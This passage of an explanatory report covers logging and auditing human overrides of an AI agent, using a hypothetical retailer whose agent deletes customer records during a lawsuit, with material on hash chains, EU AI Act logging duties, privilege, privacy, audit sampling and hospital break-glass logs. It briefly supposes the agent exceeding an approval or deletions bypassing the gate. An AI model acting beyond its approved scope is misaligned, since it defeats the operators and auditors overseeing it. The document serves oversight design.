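The protection therefore depends on when the copy leaves the building. If the system sends it to outside counsel every midnight, the employee has 14 hours after Marsh signs at 10:00 to rewrite the approval. If the gate sends the fingerprint 176 before it releases the deletion, the approval is already fixed when the agent starts. Operators' signatures also help, because changing 12 to 21 in a signed approval would also require both lawyers' private keys. The chain is still needed to reveal that an entire entry has disappeared, which a signature cannot do. Sato uses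 such a chain, specified in a companion draft, to expose later changes to an agent's account of the options it considered.

No chain can detect a lie that someone enters in the normal way. Suppose Petrie never looked at the shop sales but wrote that they listed no purchases. The system signs, hashes and preserves that sentence, so ten years later the auditor can prove that nobody has altered it, but not that it is true. Other fields may expose the lie. If the log of what she opened contains the order and the online purchases but no shop data, her reasons cannot be true as written.

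The chain also cannot detect events that nobody logged. A nightly clean-up script that bypasses the policy engine leaves no entry and so no gap. The retailer can catch this only by comparing the log with the database, which in case B should still contain 328 of the 340 records.

### What the law requires of logs

The three articles of the EU's AI Act that deal with logs cover only high-risk systems, and none applies before December 2027. *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use.

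artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19* requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Paragraph 6 of the European Commission's *Article 26* puts the same duty on deployers. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

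A deployer could comply with all of this and still be unable to say who approved an override. Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only when a system is used for remote biometric identification. The three articles do not mention an operator's reasons, and an explanation that a lawyer types into a form may not count as an automatically generated log. The separate duty to assign competent people to oversight creates the pressure to record more. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that proof of compliance with that duty is not an organisation chart but a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

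Six months would be far too short for case B, since the lawsuit may last for years. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen calls the six-month minimum a legal baseline for retention schedules. Sato recommends at least 14 months. Part 11 requires companies to keep an audit trail for at least as long as the record it concerns, but this doesn't set a sensible retention period when the agent has deleted that record. The retailer should keep the override record until the lawsuit and any appeals are over. It may have to, because an explanation of why 12 customer files are missing could itself be evidence that the retailer must preserve.

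Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for harmonised standards in several areas, including logging. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is generally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

None of the logging standards has that status yet. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is due for publication on 30 May 2027, according to its catalogue page. It is aimed mainly at organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970 (*Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*), describes common logging capabilities and an information model for events, for use alongside a risk management system. On 5 June, Smith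 (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had just reached the final draft stage and that neither text was finished. An older listing for the European adoption of ISO/IEC 24970, ISO/IEC (2025), gives a publication date of 14 June 2027.

If both dates hold, companies will have about six months after the standards are finished before the first logging duties apply. A deployer that builds an override record before the standards are finished has to choose its own fields.

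### Legal privilege and evidence of knowledge

The other side in the lawsuit may ask for the override record. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it can cover employees' communications with their company's lawyers. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so the retailer could not use it to hide that it deleted 12 records.

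Petrie's reasons are harder to classify, because they are both legal advice and the instruction that lets the agent proceed. American courts disagree about when to protect documents with two purposes. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington protected an internal investigation because legal advice was one of its significant purposes. The appeals court for the western states looked instead at the primary purpose in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). An override record exists mainly to control and document what the agent does, so the retailer should assume a court may order it to hand over the record.

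European law can be stricter about privilege. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that communications with in-house lawyers were not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. Communications with outside counsel might have been treated differently.

Even strong privilege can fail when the retailer needs it. Courts normally treat a company's instructions to preserve evidence as privileged, but in *Major Tours v. Colorel* (2009), a federal court in New Jersey ordered defendants to produce theirs after the plaintiffs made a preliminary showing that evidence had disappeared. A company can also give up its privilege by relying on its lawyer's advice in its defense. If the retailer argues that its lawyer approved the deletion, the other side can usually ask to see what she wrote on the subject.

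The retailer could write two separate documents. The override record would contain the decision, the paragraph of the order, the facts and the limits, in words that the retailer would be content for a judge to read. A memo that only the legal team can open would contain the lawyer's assessment of the retailer's position in the lawsuit. HEM's design would help because it keeps reasons in a separate store and puts only a reference number in the main log, so engineers could examine the log without seeing legal advice.

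The division can be abused. If the reason given in the override record is that the order does not cover the 12 records, but the lawyer wrote in the memo that it probably does, the retailer has two sets of reasons and the false one is in the override record. The reasons in the override record must justify the decision without the memo. Privilege would not protect the memo if the lawyer wrote it to help destroy evidence, because American law makes an exception for advice that furthers a crime or fraud.

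What people write is also evidence of what the company knew. In October 2001, as regulators began looking into the energy company Enron, a lawyer at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, suggested in an email that a colleague remind staff of the firm's document retention policy. Staff then shredded large numbers of Enron documents. Prosecutors used the lawyer's emails at trial, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong, but by then the firm had closed almost entirely.

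Writing as little as possible would be a mistake in case B, though some lawyers will conclude that operators should do so. Written reasons mostly hurt companies whose reasons were bad. The penalty for lost evidence depends heavily on intent, and a short explanation written on the day of the decision is some of the best proof of an honest reading. Without it, the retailer has only a log of 12 deletions made during a lawsuit and the lawyer's memory of why she allowed them.

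Override records can also hurt a company if its operators speculate in them. A comment like "The other side will never notice these are gone" is damaging even if the order plainly did not cover the deleted records. Operators should stick to the text and the facts, and phone a colleague if they are unsure instead of speculating in the form. Once they have resolved a doubt, they should record what it was and how they resolved it, because leaving out a serious doubt would make the record misleading.

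### Privacy of staff and customers

The override record also shows how Petrie works, since it contains her name, when she opened the request, how long she took and her explanation. European law treats this as her personal data, so the retailer has to tell her what it collects and why. Her consent would be a weak legal basis for collecting it, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. If the agent is a high-risk system, Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using it at the workplace.

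The emotion component of HEM's readiness score depends partly on software that analyses the text of operators' reasons. The AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data such as faces, voices and keystrokes, so text analysis probably falls outside it. Even so, operators may write blander explanations if they know that software will search them for emotion.

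The draft also contradicts itself about these scores. Sato requires the system to discard each operator's scores at the end of the day unless the operator agrees to longer storage. But he also requires the log, which nobody can edit, to record every score with all five components and the operator's identifier. A deployer should keep the scores out of the log and record only that the system blocked an approval.

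Sato's log stores an identifier for each operator and omits contact details, but Part 11 requires the operator's printed name on every readable copy. The retailer can follow both by keeping identifiers in the log and adding the names when an auditor prints a record.

Customers also have rights over the record. Some of the 12 customers whose records were deleted may have asked the retailer to erase their data, and they would be surprised to find their names in a permanent log of deletions. The GDPR lets a company keep data it needs for legal claims, so the retailer can hold a minimal list of customer numbers and search results while the lawsuit lasts. It should then delete the list, but if the customer numbers are part of a hash chain, removing them will break the chain. Sato notes this tension and leaves it to another specification, which provides for encrypting the data and later destroying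 the key.

Another method is to keep the customer numbers in a separate file and put only their fingerprints in the chain. The retailer adds a long random number to each customer number before calculating its fingerprint, because otherwise someone could calculate the fingerprints of a million possible customer numbers in about a second and look for a match. It stores the random numbers in the same file as the customer numbers, and can delete that file when the lawsuit ends. After that, no one can link the fingerprints to customers, but an auditor can still verify the chain.

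## Auditing overrides afterwards

An auditor can use a valid hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered the retailer's override records. The auditor still has to check whether the agent did only what the operators allowed, and whether they had good grounds for allowing it. Software can compare every action with what was allowed, but judging the grounds takes a competent person's time, so the retailer usually has to choose which overrides to review.

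### Matching actions to overrides

The auditor should start from the database's own change log, because changes that bypassed the gate don't appear in the gate's log. For each deletion, software looks for either an ordinary permission from the policy engine or an override. An override counts only if it meets the conditions the gate should have checked, such as scope, expiry and single use.

Suppose the database lists 15 deleted customer records on the Tuesday when the agent acted in case B. Twelve match the approval that Petrie and Marsh signed. Two belong to customers who had asked for erasure, and the engine permitted those deletions. The fifteenth matches nothing, so the auditor has to ask who or what deleted it. There are four kinds of problem to look for:

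| Finding | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| A deletion with no override or permission | A script or an administrator bypassed the gate, or part of the log is missing |
| A deletion outside the override's limits | The agent exceeded its approval and the gate failed to stop it |
| An override with no action | The agent failed, and in case A a court may still be waiting for the records |
| A permitted deletion of a record that a court order covered | Nobody loaded the order into the engine |

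The last problem is the hardest to find because every log entry looks normal. The auditor can catch it by checking the permitted deletions against the legal department's list of preservation orders.

Denmark checks access to health records in a similar way. *Nationwide citizen access to their health data* explains that the system looks for a hospital admission, a payment to a general practitioner or a referral that connects the doctor with the patient. If it finds none, the patient receives a letter. Auditors also check a random sample of log files twice a year. They find a small number of abuses each year, a few serious enough to lead to a sentence. The retailer could send customers similar letters about some actions, since a customer knows whether she asked the company to erase her data.

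Matching should run daily. If the retailer keeps backups for 30 days, an auditor who finds a wrongful deletion within a week can restore the record, but one who finds it at the end of the quarter may only be able to report it to the court.

### Testing the legal basis

An article published by Mondaq warns that an approval record may show that somebody approved but not what they knew or whether they evaluated the case independently. In case B, a lawyer can check whether the stored copies of the order and the purchase data justified releasing the 12 records.

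Like an operator reviewing an agent's proposal, this lawyer should ideally decide the case before seeing anyone else's answer. She should not know the outcome either, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The auditor can hide both, ask her which of the 340 records the order covers, and then compare her answer with Petrie's.

A different answer doesn't prove that Petrie was wrong, because competent lawyers disagree. The reviewer should call the override bad only if no careful lawyer could defend Petrie's reading. She should also judge the decision separately from its result. If a missing sale comes to light later, the retailer shouldn't discipline Petrie for it, but it has still lost a record that it had to keep. It needs to tell the lawyers running the case and fix the shop's reporting.

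Some decisions recorded as legal determinations will turn out to be waivers. One sign is that an operator reads the same clause narrowly when the database team wants to save space and broadly when an opposing party asks for documents. This pattern would not be visible in a single record, so the reviewer should read several decisions on the same clause together.

### Who should audit

Petrie cannot audit her own override. If she misread paragraph 3 on Monday, she will probably misread it again in the audit, and she may be personally liable for the mistake. Marsh has the same problem because he signed too. The general counsel manages both of them and is the last person in the escalation chain for case B, so the auditor should not report to him.

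The Institute of Internal Auditors presumes in its standards that an auditor is not objective about work she was responsible for in the previous year. At the retailer, internal audit could run the matching and choose the sample, and a law firm with no part in the lawsuit could review the legal determinations. Both could report to the board's audit committee. The team that runs the agent should supply the data but not select it, because an unmatched deletion may be that team's own failure.

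An outside lawyer is independent but knows less about the lawsuit than Petrie does. Petrie should therefore be able to reply before the auditor reaches a final view, and the report should include her reply.

Regulators can also inspect from outside. In May 2006, Norway's health supervisor and its data protection authority jointly examined how Haukeland University Hospital protected patient records, according to Helsetilsynet's *Elektronisk pasientjournal og taushetsplikt*. The data protection authority found shortcomings in access control at every hospital trust it inspected between 2005 and 2009. Such inspections are too rare to replace a company's own audits, but the inspectors' jobs do not depend on the organization they inspect.

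### What hospitals found in their logs

Little has been published about audits of AI agents' overrides, but hospitals have faced a similar problem for decades. Many let staff open a restricted patient record if they give a reason, which is called break-glass access. Nobody has to approve the request first, so a later audit is the main check on misuse.

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system where staff used such exceptions so often and so widely that they were almost routine. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were either preset or uninformative.

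In a later count at eight hospitals in central Norway, Røstad found that staff used the general exception 54,096 times in one month, or for 17% of all record openings, as reported in Hystad's (2014) Norwegian master's thesis, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*. They used a separate emergency function only 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised themselves and opened about half of 100,000 patients' records that way.

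Norwegian guidance in *Fact sheet 14 Access control* tells organisations to document the justification for every emergency access and to follow up each one as a departure from normal procedure. At five minutes each, 67 reviews would take less than six hours a month. Reviewing all 54,096 general exceptions would take about 4,500 hours, or the work of some 30 full-time staff. In a simulation in *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, a complete audit was unfeasible at a large hospital, and checking even a few percent of the entries was a very large job.

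The reasons staff gave for exceptions were of limited help. At Sørlandet Hospital, Hystad counted 33,577 exceptions in two months of 2013. The most common reason was "internal control/quality assurance", with 10,031 uses, while emergency access accounted for 180. Staff told Hystad that the list lacked some reasons they needed and that someone could choose the wrong one. In an earlier project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, a third of the most frequent users of exceptions did not consciously choose a reason.

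Hystad found that hospitals mostly made spot checks of these logs, or looked into cases when a patient asked or was well known, rather than reviewing them systematically. Oslo University Hospital tried software that scored 7.3 million record openings by how far they departed from normal patterns. It gave 150 a particularly high score, and managers followed up 29. That seems very few, given that 13.6% of health workers in one survey and 17.6% in another admitted reading records without a professional reason. The software may have missed a lot, since the pilot tested only eight of the 17 suspicious patterns the project had described.

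A Portuguese study followed a narrower restriction. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, studied genetic reports at a hospital in Porto. Portuguese law reserves these reports for a defined group of specialists. From May 2009 to December 2012, people outside the group tried to open a report 5,608 times. After a warning about the law and the possible consequences, they went ahead 3,071 times and gave up 2,537 times. The system asked everyone who went ahead for a reason:

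| Reason | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "I have urgency to see this report" | 1,229 | 40% |
| A reason in the user's own words | 1,008 | 33% |
| "I belong or should belong to the authorised group" | 834 | 27% |

The first reason contains no information about the patient, so an auditor cannot test it without other records. An auditor can easily check the third against a list of staff. In 525 of the reasons written in their own words, users said that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test, which an auditor could compare with the test order. At least six answers were blank, although the system was supposed to require an answer. Ferreira and colleagues also had to ask whether anyone was checking the justifications, and if so, who.

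The retailer should do better than these hospitals because someone other than the requester approves each request, and there are far fewer requests. But that advantage depends on keeping the number small. If the retailer let staff approve their own exceptions to save time, its log would soon look like Sørlandet's.

### How many overrides to review

Suppose operators grant 400 overrides in a quarter, 8 of them are bad, and the auditor has time to review 50 chosen at random. With $N$ overrides in total, $b$ bad ones and $n$ in the sample, the chance of finding at least one bad override is

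$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-b}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The bottom of the fraction counts all the samples the auditor could draw, and the top counts those with no bad override in them. For these numbers the fraction is

$$\frac{\binom{392}{50}}{\binom{400}{50}} = \frac{350}{400} \times \frac{349}{399} \times \cdots \times \frac{343}{393} \approx 0.34$$

Suppose 8 of 400 logged overrides are bad. An auditor who reviews a random sample of 50 has about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of 124. If only one of the 400 were bad, a sample of 50 would include it 12.5% of the time.

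The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad override in the sample. If she recognises only half of them, her chance of finding at least one falls from 66% to about 40%, so checking 30 records carefully may be more effective than checking 50 quickly. A clean sample also doesn't rule out bad overrides elsewhere in the log. Even if 21 of the 400 overrides were bad, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 6% of the time.

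Sampling by risk can do much better. Suppose 80 of the 400 overrides allowed a deletion or a transfer abroad, and the auditor reviews 40 of these and 10 of the other 320. Her chance of finding a bad override now depends on where the 8 bad ones are:

| Bad overrides among the 80 | Bad overrides among the 320 | Random sample of 50 | Sample by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 66% | 99% |
| 1 | 7 | 66% | 60% |
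| 0 | 8 | 66% | 23% |

The auditor will almost certainly find a problem if she is right about where the risk lies, but if she is badly wrong, a random sample would have worked better. Including the 10 ordinary overrides is a small safeguard against that error, and it also keeps operators from concluding that nobody checks minor waivers. The categories start as a guess, so the auditor should revise them as results come in.

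A sample that favors risky overrides helps auditors find bad ones, but its raw rate can overstate how common they are. Suppose an auditor reviews 50 of a quarter's 400 overrides, 40 from the 80 rated risky and 10 from the rest, and finds three bad ones, all in the risky group. Applying the sample's 6% rate to the whole quarter would suggest 24 bad overrides. But the auditor reviewed half of the risky group, so a better estimate is six there and none elsewhere, or 1.5% overall. The estimate of none elsewhere rests on only 10 reviews and could easily be wrong.

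### Numbers that mislead

A low override rate may mean that the retailer's policies fit its work, that the detector misses conflicts, that operators refuse valid requests, or that staff have found another way to do the work. In Porto, overrides with a written reason fell by almost 60% in 2012 compared with the two previous years. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether staff needed the reports less, had switched to the preset reasons, or were reading the same information on paper or in other software.

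Taken alone, the Norwegian emergency function's rate of use was excellent, at 67 uses a month across eight hospitals. The rate was low at least partly because staff had an easier exception to use. The retailer's override rate would also be low if its operators recorded awkward waivers as "corrected data". An auditor should therefore check the override rate alongside the number of unmatched deletions and the number of manual changes to the engine's rules or facts.

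A rising count can also mislead. In Porto, attempts to open genetic reports rose from about 55 a month before the warning existed to 144 afterwards, while the number of stored reports rose from 2,875 to 7,774 over the same periods. Ferreira and colleagues thought the increase in attempts should be investigated, but attempts grew by a factor of about 2.6 and reports by about 2.7, so behaviour may not have changed.

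Ferreira and colleagues count the 2,537 abandoned attempts as unauthorised access that the warning prevented, but some of those users may have needed the report to treat a patient. Auditing can also discourage legitimate work. In one survey Hystad cites, 5.1% of health workers said they had at least once avoided information they should have read because the system logs access. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the log had stopped them. Likewise, a lawyer at the retailer may refuse to comply with a genuine court order if they expect to be blamed for every approval.

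Comparisons between operators need the most care. Over two months at Sørlandet, secretaries used exceptions an average of 19.9 times each and senior doctors 7.6 times. But secretaries handle requests for documents from outside the hospital, so the gap is little evidence of who was careless. A fair comparison at the retailer would be between one litigation lawyer's preservation cases and another's.

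Even then, an operator's record depends heavily on chance. An operator who makes a bad decision 5% of the time has a 13% chance of making no bad decisions in 40 overrides and a 14% chance of making four or more. A manager who looked at only one quarter could praise one operator and punish another who was equally good.

Repeated wording is a more useful signal, though it doesn't prove misconduct. Of the three people who overrode most often in Porto, one chose "urgency" 134 times, another always claimed to belong to the authorised group, and the third wrote 124 times that they had requested the patient's test. The second person may have been missing from the group's list. An auditor can check that with one phone call, and if the claim is true, the hospital should correct the list.

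### When repeated overrides should change the policy

If the owner of the disclosure policy has waived it for 30 verified court orders in a row, the policy is wrong. The retailer should add an exception for records named in a verified order. A lawyer would still verify each order, but the policy owner would no longer have to approve each waiver.

The informative reasons in Røstad and Edsberg's log gave them starting points for working out how staff could get the access they needed without an exception. They thought more structured logging would make this easier. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that access rules should follow the process of caring for a patient, which often changes in ways that fixed roles cannot account for.

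Better preset reasons make an override log easier to read, but they don't reduce the number of overrides if the rule still blocks ordinary work. Hystad reports that Røstad used the log to propose six new preset reasons. The software at Sørlandet already offered equivalents of four of them, and staff there still used exceptions more than 16,000 times a month.

Repeated overrides are a reason to change a policy only if the organisation is free to change it. In Porto, the hospital's board and ethics commission had drawn up the list of authorised specialists, so they could add a geneticist they had forgotten. But if the law reserved the reports for specialists in genetics, they could not open them to every doctor who had ordered a test, however often doctors gave that as their reason. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the law itself may not match how hospitals work. That argument would have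 to go to the legislature, and until the law changed, 525 similar overrides might all be breaches of it.

At the retailer, whoever granted most of the waivers should not also change the policy, for the same reason that Petrie should not audit herself. The auditor can recommend a change, the policy's owner can draft it, and a lawyer can confirm that the old rule isn't needed to meet a legal duty.

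### When one determination becomes a rule

After case B, an engineer might suggest saving Petrie's time by adding a rule to the engine. The rule would treat customers with no recorded purchase of the product from 2021 to 2023 as outside the preservation order and let the agent delete their expired records without asking. It would resemble her decision but leave out most of what made that decision sound.

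Petrie decided what to do with 12 records on a particular day, after a colleague had searched the shop sales and returns by hand. The engine may not be able to repeat that search. The court may also extend the order to 2024, or a second lawsuit may concern customers who complained about the product without buying it. Petrie would notice a new order or lawsuit, but the rule would keep deleting records until somebody remembered to amend it.

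A mistake also does more damage once it becomes a rule. If Petrie misread the order, the retailer wrongly deleted 12 records. If the agent applies the same misreading as a rule and deletes 12 records a week, the retailer will have lost 624 by the end of a year. Each deletion will look lawful in the log, and no operator will have the chance to question it. Meanwhile, the override rate will fall, which a manager may take as a sign of success.

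The retailer can reuse Petrie's determination for similar cases if the rule keeps its conditions. If every such case went to her, she would soon be approving the same request every week and might stop reading it. The rule should apply only to the version of the order that she read, require a fresh search of all three data sources, and send the case to a person if any source is missing. It should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, and stop at once if the court issues anything new in the lawsuit. A second lawyer should approve the rule, since it affects far more records than the original decision did.

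The auditor's sample should also include deletions made under such a rule, although they no longer count as overrides. The most useful ones to review are those where the facts differ from Petrie's 12 cases, for example because the customer returned the product or shares an account with someone who bought it.
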